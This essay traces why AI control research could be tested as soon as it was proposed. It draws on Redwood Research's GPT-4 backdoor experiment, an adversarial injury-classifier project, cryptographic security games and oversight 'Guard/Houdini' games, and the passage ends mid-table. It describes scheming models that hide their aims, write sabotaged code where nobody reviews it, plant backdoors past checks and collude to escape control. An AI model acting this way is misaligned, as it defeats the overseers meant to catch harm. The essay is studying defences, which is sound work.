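# Why AI control could be tested as soon as it was proposed

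## What was proposed and tested in late 2023

AI control is the study of safeguards meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if the system is misaligned and works against them. Alignment, an older effort, tries to make an AI system want, or reliably do, what its developers and users intend. Control researchers suppose that this has failed, perhaps without anybody noticing, and ask what would still stop the system from doing damage. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research published the paper that launched the field in December 2023. It already contained an experiment, which is unusual in AI safety, where many ideas waited years for a test.

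Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI* traces the split between the two approaches to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguished "motivation selection", which shapes what an AI wants, from "capability control", which limits what it can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists several methods of limiting an AI. "Boxing" minimizes its contact with the outside world. "Stunting" limits its abilities or the information it gets, and "tripwires" are tests run without the AI's knowledge that shut it down if it crosses some boundary. Even then, it was clear that an AI needs some contact with the outside world to be useful, and that an AI stunted enough to be safe may be too weak to be worth running.

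Companies now do some of both. They train models on human ratings, which works on motivation, and they "sandbox" AI agents (systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal) by keeping them away from the parts of a computer where they could do real damage. AI control belongs on Bostrom's capability side. It adds the assumption that there is an intelligent opponent inside the system, and it measures how well the safeguards work against that opponent. Bostrom's catch applies here too, because a safeguard that blocks everything is safe but useless. Testers therefore have to measure how much useful work still gets done as well as how much harm gets through.

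### The terms, in one example

Suppose a company uses an AI it does not trust to write its software. Control researchers worry most about scheming, in which an AI deliberately hides its aims while working against its overseers. A scheming AI might write careful code when it expects a review and sabotage code it expects nobody to read. It might also plant a backdoor, a flaw deliberately hidden in a program to make it misbehave on certain inputs. For example, a login page with a backdoor might admit anyone who types a particular name.

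Two teams act this out to test the company's precautions, because waiting for a real AI to do it would be a poor test. The blue team sets up the safeguards, and the red team plays an AI trying to defeat them. In the software company, the blue team decides how to check the code and the red team tries to get a backdoor past the check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this format a control evaluation and specifies that human red-teamers take charge of every model that the scenario treats as untrusted.

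In most AI red-teaming, which Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) treats as a pillar of risk assessment, people play malicious users and look for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. In a control evaluation, the model is instead the attacker, and the safeguards around it are the target. Singapore AISI notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. This is also true in control evaluations, so a blue team's good score is only as reliable as the red team it faced.

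Ground truth is an independent way to know the right answer, such as running a program's tests to see whether it works. A stand-in test uses a simpler task or system in place of the one the idea is about. One example is asking a present-day chatbot to play a schemer, because nobody has a confirmed schemer to test.

### The proposal and the experiment

*AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, is the original paper on control, according to Redwood Research's *Reading List*. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and indexes papers, dates it to 12 December 2023. The same group published the fullest statement of the agenda in an essay a month later. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who thinks the agenda aims at the wrong problem, quotes the essay's central passage in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). In it, the group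 wrote that AI companies should make sure their safety measures "prevent unacceptably bad outcomes, even if the AIs are misaligned" and try to subvert those measures. The group thought companies could meet this standard with "no fundamental research breakthroughs", at least for "early transformatively useful AIs", meaning the first systems able to do work that changes the world, well short of superintelligence. They also thought that meeting it would substantially reduce the risk from AIs that try to subvert their overseers.

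The remark about breakthroughs is relevant to the timing because if the safeguards need no new discovery, people can assemble them from existing parts and test them. But the remark is a forecast about future systems, which no experiment on 2023 models could confirm.

The experiment was small and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the untrusted model. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes GPT-4 as a "stand-in" for a potentially deceptive model. GPT-4's task was to write programs that solve short coding problems. The red team tried to get programs with backdoors accepted, and the blue team tried to stop them while still getting working code. The researchers scored both the backdoors that got through and the usefulness of the resulting code. The reading notes *CAIAC Papers Week 5* (2025) report that, with a well-designed set-up, the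 blue team could get useful programming out of GPT-4 while keeping it from inserting backdoors.

The test differed from real use in two ways. GPT-4 acted on instructions and had no known scheme of its own, and the tasks were self-contained puzzles, not the long, complicated work a company would give an AI.

### Five explanations for the timing

Here, "lag" means the time from the first public statement of an idea specific enough to test to the first published result. Going by the paper alone, control's lag was zero. This may be because Redwood's researchers had defined safety as a game that people could play, but there are at least four other possible explanations, some of which would make the zero lag less impressive.

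Control may have been testable early because it can be set up as a game. It is hard to find out what an AI wants, since a good model and a model on its best behaviour look the same from outside. Control researchers avoid this problem by telling a model to try to beat a defence and measuring how well it does. In the words of *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a conference it hosted with Redwood, this framing "turns safety into a capabilities question". Researchers can get a numerical result without a theory of the model's real aims. If the game form explains why control was tested early, other safety proposals with players, rules and a score should also have reached experiment quickly.

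A control evaluation needs capable models, though, and until shortly before 2023 there may not have been any. The coding problems came from APPS, a collection that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. The best model they tried, GPT-Neo, produced fully correct programs for 1.12 per cent of the problems, and for only about 4 per cent of the introductory ones. GPT-3, a far larger model that they did not train specially for the task, got 0.06 per cent overall. A control evaluation on those models would have had almost no useful work to protect, and the red team's model could seldom have written a working program, let alone one with a well-hidden flaw.

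Redwood's researchers had a milder form of the same problem. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded about two years after the control paper, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall an earlier project on detecting when an AI tampers with the measurements people use to judge its work. Greenblatt says the models they had for it were "just very dumb", which made a lot of things harder. On this view, control could be tested quickly mainly because Redwood had the idea in the year GPT-4 came out. Other ideas that needed a capable model should then have become testable at about the same time, whether or not they involved games.

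Code is also unusually easy to check, because a computer can mark an answer by running it. APPS has 10,000 problems and 131,777 test cases, with an average of 21.2 per problem in the half reserved for testing. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that good evaluation of most other kinds of text needs human judges, which takes time and money. The tests do sometimes pass wrong programs. Of twelve programs that passed on problems with only two test cases, eight were wrong, though Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that such errors affect under 1 per cent of those problems.

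The test cases established whether the code was useful. A larger gap is that they could reveal little about backdoors, which are built to stay inactive on ordinary inputs. The game filled this gap because the red team knew which programs it had tampered with. This makes the game format hard to separate from the easily obtained ground truth in this experiment. A safety game played on questions with no answer key might separate them.

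Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, replied to Wentworth that getting useful research out of a scheming AI is also part of control. He said Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent concentrated catastrophes instead because that problem is "simpler for various technical reasons". Redwood had the same game in mind for both problems and began with the one that was easier to study. This suggests that the game's form does not by itself explain why control could be tested so soon, although Shlegeris does not spell out the technical reasons.

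Redwood's researchers had spent the preceding years running experiments on language models, many of them disappointing. Shlegeris and Greenblatt estimate that the control project took about four months, with an average of two or three people working on it. Roughly a month of that went on finding a set-up they liked. They don't quite agree on why it went so fast. Greenblatt credits having very few people who owned the whole project. Shlegeris thinks that working in parallel also helped, but says he doesn't really know, and suspects they "got really lucky" with problems that happened to be easy to study. They are recalling their own success, so their accounts deserve some skepticism, though people trying to flatter themselves don't usually credit luck.

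By their account, while the two were still deciding what to work on, they concluded that ideas that are easy to evaluate and to improve by trial and error might matter much more than others. Greenblatt now thinks they somewhat overrated this. They may therefore have chosen control partly because it was easy to test, in which case the short gap between proposal and testing reflects their taste in projects as much as any property of control.

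The last explanation is that the zero lag between proposal and test is an artefact of publication. A group that publishes an idea only once it has a result will always show no lag, however long it had been writing or talking about the idea beforehand. Redwood did leave work unpublished, including most of Greenblatt's research on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Control, too, grew out of a planning exercise that Shlegeris had been presenting in talks for years. If holding ideas back explains the timing, the proper comparison is between the dates when people first had their ideas, which are much harder to establish than publication dates.

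A capable model, an answer key, a practised team and the game form could all have been necessary, and the game form may have been the one that nobody had supplied before. It may also have been a convenient way to describe an experiment that the same people would have run in 2023 anyway.

### What depends on the answer

Many people who work on AI safety hope that early, roughly human-level AI will do much of the research needed to make stronger AI safe. Wentworth says the control agenda rests on this hope. Anyone who shares it has to decide which research to do now and which to leave to AIs that may later do it faster and more cheaply.

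The history of control is evidence about whether to wait before testing a safety idea, but the lesson depends on why control wasn't tested earlier. If models weren't capable enough, trying to test control in 2019 would have been wasted effort, and it is reasonable to wait on other ideas that need stronger models than exist today. If the missing piece was a definition, waiting looks much worse. Someone could have written that definition years earlier without any model, and there may be other vague safety ideas that somebody could turn into a playable contest this year.

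Easily obtained ground truth would suggest a division of labour between AIs and people. AIs doing safety research should make quick progress wherever a computer can mark the answers, since they can try many safeguards and score each one. They would be least reliable where a computer can't mark the answers, which is where Wentworth expects trouble. In that essay, Wentworth fears that early AI will produce safety research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong, on problems so hard to verify that the people in charge do not find out until they have built something much more powerful. If the game form can provide scores for questions that have no answer key, people would need to work out the rules of such games before handing the research over to AIs.

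## The written record of when the idea appeared and when it was tested

The first test of AI control is easy to date. Redwood Research's paper is dated 12 December 2023, and in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, the Redwood essay that sets out the agenda, Shlegeris and Greenblatt wrote that they knew of no other research that explicitly demonstrated a control evaluation or used one to judge a safeguard. The idea is harder to date, because people had talked about restricting AIs for years before anyone at Redwood ran an experiment.

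The lag for an idea runs from the first public statement specific enough to test to the first published result. Most of the difficulty in measuring it is deciding what counts as "specific enough". A statement is specific enough if a competent stranger could set up an experiment from it without inventing the measure of success. "Keep a dangerous AI in a box" fails because the stranger would have to decide what the AI is trying to do, what counts as getting out, and how much useful work can be given up to keep it in. "Public" excludes private conversations and internal notes. "Published" includes blog posts with numerical results, because AI safety researchers often post results months before a conference accepts them. These choices are a bit arbitrary, and requiring peer review would make nearly all the lags longer.

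### Three places to start the clock

The oldest candidate is boxing. In the podcast interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (AXRP, 2024), the host, Daniel Filan, recalled that AI safety people had talked a lot about boxing ten years earlier, and asked how control differed. Greenblatt answered that in some sense one could just rename control "boxing", though Redwood thinks that is a much worse name. Counting from Bostrom's 2014 book, which described boxing, gives a lag of about nine years. But the count shouldn't really start there, because general advice to limit an AI's contact with the world doesn't pass the rule. The nine-year figure is also right only if nobody published a test of boxing before Redwood did, which is hard to be sure of for so loose an idea.

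People also weren't waiting during those years for the means to run a test. Shlegeris and Greenblatt wrote in their essay that people worried about an AI takeover had already considered and rejected arguments that sounded like theirs. Machine learning researchers new to the worry often offered control as a reason for optimism, but they usually ignored the reasons to expect it to be hard, such as AIs colluding with one another or working against the safeguards. An idea can go untested for a long time, even if the test would be easy, when the experts interested in it have dismissed it.

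A second, later starting point is mid-2023, about five months before the experiment, when Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed on a forum that developers test their oversight of an AI by having an adversary try to get bad behaviour past it. Their later essay treats control evaluations as a specific type of this test, so the proposal is a good candidate for the first testable statement. But it covered more than control, so whether it states the same idea is a judgement call.

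If the idea is dated from the December 2023 paper, the lag between proposal and test is zero. The essay doesn't change this, because it came out after the experiment. Redwood Research lists it as "our original essay" and dates it to May 2024, but that appears to be the date of the copy on the lab's blog. A note on that copy says the essay first appeared on the forum LessWrong, where ryan_greenblatt and Buck (2024) posted it under those usernames on 24 January 2024. The January date fits the 13 December announcement of *AI Control* (2023), in which the team promised to publish its argument for the approach "in the coming weeks".

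The gap between the experiment and the essay was therefore six weeks, not the five months the reading list suggests. Treating the essay as the first full statement of the idea would give a lag of minus six weeks. A negative lag suggests that the rule doesn't work well for a group that publishes its evidence before its argument.

Going by what Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall, AI control took roughly half a year to get from a first conversation to a paper. The conversation was a meeting with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra suggested that they spend the last 20 minutes on what they would do if they had to align AIs right now. Greenblatt then spent two weeks on the question, followed by what Shlegeris loosely recalls as two months. They noticed that almost every promising method they could lay out clearly would stop an AI from doing something, detect it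 if it did, or set up checks and balances, and they generalized this into control. The project itself took another four months or so.

### The injury classifier

Redwood had set attackers against a safeguard before, in its first research project, which began in mid-2021. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had proposed the project. The team wanted to make an AI system so reliable that even someone trying to make it fail could not. They used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that a model handles badly, researchers train the model on those inputs, and both steps are repeated.

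Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, consider an AI doing a job in which a single failure could be catastrophic. People can recognize a catastrophe by looking closely at an output, but they can't do this for every output. They might check tens of thousands during training, while the system would later produce hundreds of millions.

The experiment used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model received three sentences of a fan fiction story and had to write one more without introducing a physical injury to any character. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, about 4,300 of the stories were about a single teenage spy. Deciding what counted as an injury was difficult, and the team eventually wrote an eight-page document on edge cases.

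The researchers filtered the story-writing model's output with a second, smaller model instead of training the story-writing model itself to avoid injuries. This classifier estimated how likely each proposed sentence was to describe an injury, and the system threw out any sentence that scored above a strict threshold. For the first version, paid contractors labelled 166,210 short passages, about a tenth of which described an injury.

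Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier wrongly accepted. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful passages, and in the third, contractors rewrote passages using a software tool. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the latest examples.

The results combine the paper's figures with those in the first report, which Redwood Research posted in May 2022:

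| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of filtered sentences with an injury | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a random test set | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Without any filter, about 2.5 per cent of the sentences contained an injury, so nearly all of the improvement on ordinary stories came from the strict threshold, before adversarial training began. The further drop with adversarial training, from 0.003 to 0.002 per cent, was well within the error bars. The system rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, but the story-writing model could always propose another, and human raters saw almost no loss of quality.

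The training helped against deliberate attack, but only by about doubling the time contractors needed to find a failure, which was still less than an hour. One commenter on the first report said they had hoped for an approach that raised robustness by many orders of magnitude.

The project showed how useful an adversary is for measurement. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would take 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Most of that saving came from searching deliberately, since contractors without the tool needed only 20 minutes to find a failure.

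### Why the team thought it had fallen short

The team judged the project more harshly in September 2022, in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. Flagrant failures also remained. After the paper came out, a team member took about 40 minutes to construct an unmistakably violent passage that the classifier accepted. The team also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks. It apologized for the tone of its first report, which it now thought was too positive.

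Some of this was poor execution. The instructions rewarded contractors for pushing the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so most wrote borderline cases, and the classifier trained on few of the worst cases. The researchers also updated the model only once while collecting the final round of attacks, which let contractors reuse tricks that worked. Because of choices like these, the result was weak and hard to interpret in either direction, and the team didn't think it had shown that adversarial training fails.

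A deeper problem with the task was that the classifier could miss an injury because it misunderstood the story, as even a model "trying its best" might. A bigger model would have made fewer of these mistakes, but researchers would have learned little about alignment from the improvement. The team concluded that it should study tasks in which a model must be capable to cause a catastrophe. It also planned to move to simple tasks that a computer could check, because working with contractors was slow.

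The control experiment fits both lessons because hiding a backdoor in working code takes skill and a computer can run the code. Shlegeris and Greenblatt trace control to the planning exercise rather than directly to the injury project.

The game form alone probably does not explain why control was quick to test, because the injury project had that form too. It had attackers, a defence and a score, and Shlegeris describes it in hindsight as an "iterative red team/blue team game". Its first report took roughly ten months, with six or more people working on it for much of that time, whereas control took two or three people about four months.

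One difference is that the injury task had no automatic way to establish the right answer, which Ziegler and colleagues give as their main reason for using human attackers. The injury team was also aiming for near perfection, while a control evaluation gives an informative score whichever side does better. Shlegeris now thinks the injury team should have set a lower bar and published sooner.

### An outside critique and a reply

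In March 2023, between the two projects, a group of outside critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They pointed out that the lab had changed its agenda several times. It had largely dropped adversarial training for interpretability and was now moving away from that too, and several people had lost their jobs with each change. The critics praised Redwood's willingness to abandon work that wasn't succeeding. But they blamed some of the disruption on a shortage of senior machine learning researchers, and called the failure of the injury project wholly unsurprising after almost a decade of failed attempts at similar defences.

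Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood part-time, replied that one could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project that fails. Steinhardt thought Redwood had picked a good problem and executed badly, mainly by taking too long to see that its approach wouldn't work. It had also taken on two hard goals at once by letting attackers write anything they liked and defining failure in a way that only people could judge. Redwood cared mostly about unrestricted attacks, so Steinhardt would have started with the simplest case that allowed them. The critics answered that they hadn't meant to fault the choice of problem, and they revised that part of their text.

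As an adviser, Steinhardt was hardly neutral, but the reply also contains an admission unflattering to everyone involved. After the injury paper, Redwood tried a series of simpler settings with unrestricted attackers, with Steinhardt advising. The team stopped after several months with less progress than it wanted, when one or two months should have been enough to decide.

This episode makes it less likely that checkable answers alone explain how quickly control was tested. The team had said it would use tasks that a computer could check, and it still had an adversary, but the work stalled. The models may have been too weak. The aim was also more demanding, because making a model robust to every attack is harder than measuring how often a set of safeguards fails. If either explanation is right, a change in 2023 may also have helped, either the release of GPT-4 or Redwood's move to a different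 question.

### Why a lag of zero explains so little

Suppose two labs have the same idea in January and both have results by December. The first posts the idea immediately, while the second waits to publish the idea and the result together. Under the counting rule, the first lab has a lag of eleven months and the second a lag of zero, though they worked at the same speed.

Redwood has done both. It introduced the injury project in a public post before it had results, and it introduced control, at least under that name, in a paper that already included the experiment. Much of the difference between the two public lags therefore comes from publishing habits. Working time is a fairer comparison, and the gap is smaller, at about ten months for the injury project and four for control, or six if planning counts.

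The record also leaves out ideas that never reached a published test. Shlegeris and Greenblatt mention theoretical work on a variant of adversarial training, which didn't go anywhere. They also wrote a good deal about "consistency losses", a training method that penalizes a model for inconsistency, but never found an experiment on it that excited them. Neither idea has a lag under the rule, because neither led to a published result. If Redwood had announced every idea immediately, control might look like the one quick success among many slow or abandoned projects. The critics had made a related complaint that the lab was hard to judge because much of its research was never shared outside it.

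Another problem is that people chose control as the case to explain because it was tested early. Anyone who picks a case for the short lag between proposal and test, then searches its features for the cause, will probably find a candidate, and control's game form is easy to notice.

Ideas published before anyone had tested them are better evidence, especially if other people ran the tests. One example is an auditing game that a researcher proposed to Redwood in 2021, before there was a result. The lag between proposing and testing such an idea can still be short, but it can't be zero just because the idea and its test were published together.

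## What it means to define safety as a game

Redwood's two projects don't make clear how much it helps to set up a test as a game. The benefit is easier to see in cryptography, where researchers have defined security through games since the 1980s.

Cryptographers needed games because the obvious definitions of a secure cipher fail. An eavesdropper who can't work out the key might still find a way to read messages without it, so protecting the key isn't enough. Requiring that nobody can undo the encryption isn't enough either. *Symmetric Encryption*, a set of lecture notes by Bellare and Rogaway, gives the example of a missile command centre that only ever sends two messages, "fire" and "don't fire", and always encrypts each in the same way. An eavesdropper who records a message and then sees a missile take off can read every later order without finding the key or undoing the encryption. A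 designer could add this failure to a list of things a cipher must prevent, but the list would never end.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali encountered the problem in card games when they were students at Berkeley. A scheme for playing poker over the telephone with encrypted cards turned out to leak one bit of information about the hidden cards, and a player who learns even the colour of an opponent's card has an unfair advantage. Their 1982 paper, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, proposed a cipher that would give an eavesdropper no information about the message.

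The journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), defined "no information" by comparing games. In one game, an adversary guesses some fact about a random message without seeing anything. In another, the adversary chooses which fact to guess and sees the encrypted message before guessing. The cipher is secure if seeing the encrypted message doesn't improve the adversary's chances. For example, if 70 per cent of a client's orders to a broker are purchases, anybody can guess "buy" and be right 70 per cent of the time. If the cipher is secure, an eavesdropper who intercepts the encrypted order can't do any better.

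Goldwasser and Micali also described a simpler contest. A "message-finder" looks for two messages whose encryptions a "line-tapper" can tell apart, and the cipher is secure if no message-finder with realistic computing power can find such a pair. They proved that any cipher secure in this contest is also secure in the guessing games. Cryptographers can therefore use the simpler contest, because any other kind of leak would also let a line-tapper tell two messages apart.

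The paper also contained a cipher that met the definition if a certain problem in number theory is hard. Goldwasser and Micali published their game together with a first result, as Redwood's researchers did forty years later.

### The chosen-plaintext game

Goldwasser and Micali worked on public-key ciphers, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the receiver can decrypt it. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, compared four definitions for ciphers with a shared secret key. The one that Bellare and Rogaway teach goes like this:

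1. A referee picks a secret key at random and tosses a coin to set a hidden bit to 0 or 1.
2. The attacker, who knows neither, submits two messages of the same length, one on the left and one on the right.
3. The referee encrypts the left message if the bit is 0 and the right message if it is 1, and gives the attacker the result.
4. The attacker can submit more pairs, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results. The key and the bit stay the same.
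5. The attacker guesses the bit.

The messages must have the same length because nobody expects a cipher to hide how long a message is. An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time, so the score, called the attacker's advantage, measures the distance from one half:

advantage = |2 · Pr(correct) − 1|

Here Pr(correct) is the probability that the guess is right. The absolute value bars keep the score positive for an attacker who is usually wrong, since that attacker could usually be right by reversing every guess.

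A cipher like the missile centre's always encrypts a given message in the same way. The attacker picks two different messages, X and Y, and submits the pair (X, Y) followed by the pair (Y, Y). If the hidden bit is 1, the referee encrypts Y both times and the results match. If the bit is 0, the referee encrypts X and then Y, and the results must differ because otherwise the receiver couldn't tell the two messages apart. The attacker can therefore guess the bit correctly every time, so the advantage is |2 × 1 − 1| = 1, the highest possible.

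Bellare and Rogaway prove that this attack works on every cipher of this kind, however good its components are. A secure cipher must use randomness, or something like a counter, so that the same message is encrypted differently each time. They call this a dramatic departure from the popular idea of encryption as a fixed code.

An attacker who tosses a coin has an advantage of |2 × 0.5 − 1| = 0. Between these extremes, anyone playing the game has to estimate the probability from a record of guesses. If an attacker is right in 5,100 games out of 10,000, the estimated probability is 0.51 and the estimated advantage is 0.02. That is only modest evidence of a flaw, because a coin-tosser would get at least 5,100 right about 2 per cent of the time. Equally strong evidence for an advantage of 0.002 would take about a million games.

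### Being a game, being runnable and being informative

The coin-tosser also shows that a game with exact rules, which anyone could run right away, can produce a worthless result. A coin-tossing attacker scores 0 against the missile centre's cipher, which is about as bad as a cipher can be. Anyone who looked only at that score would conclude that the cipher was excellent, but with this attacker the score doesn't measure the cipher's quality.

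Three properties are easy to confuse: a game defines a test, people can run the test now, and the result is informative. A contest between AIs far more capable than today's can have clear rules, but nobody can run it because those AIs don't exist. Running a program's tests is often informative even though it involves no adversary.

A definition can be formal without being informative. In *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, the writer recalls a colleague's formula that supposedly meant an operating system had no leaks. The writer proved that every function satisfied it. The colleague wasn't embarrassed, and said they would have to find another formula to prove.

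A game-based definition can also come well before anyone knows whether a system could satisfy it. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, recalls that this happened with zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When the definition appeared, researchers wondered whether such proofs existed for any hard problem. They later showed that these proofs do exist if some easily computed functions are hard to reverse. The clear game gave researchers a question they could work on, even though finding the answer could take a long time.

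### What a proof covers

A cipher is defined as secure only if it withstands every attacker with a practical amount of computing time and a practical number of queries. Nobody can play against all of them, so cryptographers use a proof called a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attacker into a method for solving a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. If the problem really is hard, no such attacker can succeed, including those nobody has thought of.

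Damgård's *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* lists what such a proof leaves open. The mathematical problem might be easy, since researchers don't know how to prove that any suitable problem is hard. The attacker might do something outside the rules, such as measuring radiation from the equipment. The reduction might also be inefficient. Suppose the hard problem takes 2^80 steps, and any attack that breaks the cipher in T steps can be turned into a method for solving the problem in T² steps. The proof then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^40 steps, or about a trillion, which an ordinary computer can do in an hour.

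Even so, playing the game gives only a lower bound on the best possible attacker's advantage. If one attacker achieves an advantage of 0.3, the best achieves at least 0.3, but an attacker who never played might do better. Playing can therefore show that a cipher is broken but not that it is secure. A proof gives an upper bound on the advantage of any attacker within the stated limits, provided its assumptions hold.

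### The dispute over provable security

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued since 2004 that cryptographers put too much faith in these proofs. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they wrote that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to misleading papers. Some cryptographers thought the field's main journal shouldn't print the article. The editor printed it as a "position paper", a category that Maurer introduced in the same issue in *Editor's Note* (2007).

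Goldreich, who had written dozens of articles of the kind being criticized, replied that the claims were "utterly wrong". An attacker acts after the designer has finished, and usually in a way the designer didn't expect, so the designer's intuition and lists of known attacks are poor guides. Goldreich thinks designers can justify assumptions about how much an attacker can compute, but not about which strategy the attacker will choose.

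Others were less absolute. In *The Koblitz Controversy*, Katz (2007) was angry about a later article by Koblitz but granted that the earlier papers had some valid points. In a comment under that post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak defended the definitions separately from the proofs, writing that no encryption scheme had been perfect when first suggested and that formal definitions let people improve on each other's work by finding proofs and counterexamples.

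Damgård accepts most of the limits that Koblitz and Menezes describe but draws the opposite conclusion. An attack broke an older encryption standard without solving the hard problem that the standard relied on. Even an inefficient reduction would have ruled out that attack, and Damgård says design errors usually allow attacks of this kind.

By 2019 the two sides had moved closer, at least on paper. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) accept that proofs impose discipline on designers and rule out whole categories of attack. Their best counterexample is Bluetooth, the short-range wireless standard. In 2009 a cryptographer published what he called a rigorous proof that its method for pairing two devices was secure. Nine years later, two researchers published a simple attack that worked on every implementation. In the pairing method, the devices exchange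 points on a curve and check that nobody has altered them. In the proof the check covered each whole point, but real devices checked only one of its two coordinates.

The Bluetooth proof was about a slightly different system from the one people used. Damgård gives an example that the usual definitions don't cover. An eavesdropper records all the traffic on a network and then breaks into some of the computers, choosing each one based on what the earlier ones revealed. The usual definitions involve a single key that the attacker never obtains. Damgård knew of no proof that ordinary encryption ensures the eavesdropper learns only the messages sent to the computers it broke into, although this seems obvious.

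Both cases support Koblitz and Menezes's point that a game can leave out what a real attacker would do. But they don't support giving up precise definitions. Researchers could say exactly what had gone wrong with Bluetooth because the proof's assumptions were stated precisely.

### Applying this to AI control

Control researchers adopted the game from cryptography but mostly left out the proofs. Complaints about faulty proofs therefore hardly apply to them, but the complaint about definitions that omit real attackers applies fully. A few researchers would like more mathematics. According to *ControlConf 2026*, Jonathan Bostock argued at the conference that researchers should treat sets of safeguards as formal mathematical objects, because the safeguards' failures are too subtle to catch by intuition. Goldreich made a similar argument about ciphers.

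The game's main attraction for control researchers, that they can test a model without knowing what it wants, rests on simple arithmetic. An AI does the kind of harm they worry about only if it tries to and succeeds:

Pr(harm) = Pr(tries) × Pr(succeeds if it tries)

Control researchers can't measure the first probability, so they assume the worst and set it to 1. The risk can then be no higher than the probability of success, which depends on the model's abilities and on the safeguards. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts to get a backdoor past a company's checks and 3 succeed. If the company's AI is no better at this than the red team, it will succeed in at most about 0.3 per cent of its attempts. The company can estimate this limit without knowing whether the AI would ever try.

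This is why an ordinary model can stand in for a misaligned one. The cipher game works the same way whether the attacker is a spy or a student doing an exercise, because the score depends only on the guesses. A backdoor written on instruction is as hard to detect as the same backdoor written out of malice. A test of motives is harder to set up because someone first has to produce a model with that motive.

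The argument depends on the phrase "no better at this than the red team". A model told to attack might refuse, make little effort or lack the practice that a determined schemer would have. Testers therefore need good elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Otherwise, they learn little about whether the safeguards would stop a more capable attacker.

Cryptographers can state their assumption about an attacker's power more easily, because they can limit the attacker to, say, 2^80 steps of computation. Control researchers have no comparable unit for capability. They can say that an attacker is about as capable as GPT-4, but it's hard to know what a result against that attacker implies about a somewhat more capable model.

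### Vague goals and common scores

If a clear game helps researchers make progress, its absence should slow them down. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this is happening in research on attacks on language models. They are concerned with malicious users, not misaligned models.

They compare this work with earlier research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. There the attacker had to change the label by altering the picture by no more than a fixed amount, so anyone could check who had won. With language models, the attacker usually wants a "harmful" answer, and people disagree about what is harmful. Researchers often ask another language model to judge, but such judges can be only slightly more accurate than chance. Some tests also count copying copyrighted text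 as a security failure, even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid it. A poor score may then reflect a design choice rather than a weakness under attack.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest working on narrower problems with clear outcomes. For example, researchers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular input, and attackers would try to extract the key.

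A clearly defined game doesn't guarantee that defences are tested well. Image classification had one, and researchers still broke more than 50 published defences, often with attacks that already existed when the defences came out. The defenders had tested against weak attackers, but the clear rules at least let other people show that the defences failed.

Schwinn and colleagues also discuss objections to their proposal. Real attackers face whole systems with filters and monitoring, so a narrow problem may leave out what matters most. People have found serious weaknesses in language models that automatic attacks missed. It is also hard to tell how much vagueness has slowed progress, since these models are expensive to run and automatic attacks on them are weak for technical reasons too. Their position paper argues that vagueness is a cause but doesn't measure its effect.

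*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly what researchers can do once they have a common score. It studies how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one, and how this changes as both improve. In its games, a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to escape it. The researchers instruct ordinary language models to play both parts.

They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. Each model gets one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and the difference predicts who will win:

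Pr(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score) / 400))

The Guard wins half its games when the scores are equal and 1 in 11 when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays as well as anyone can. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern.

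They went on to four games that resemble oversight more closely:

| Game | What happens | As general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer | Both sides improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | Two models argue before a judge, who is the Guard | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level |
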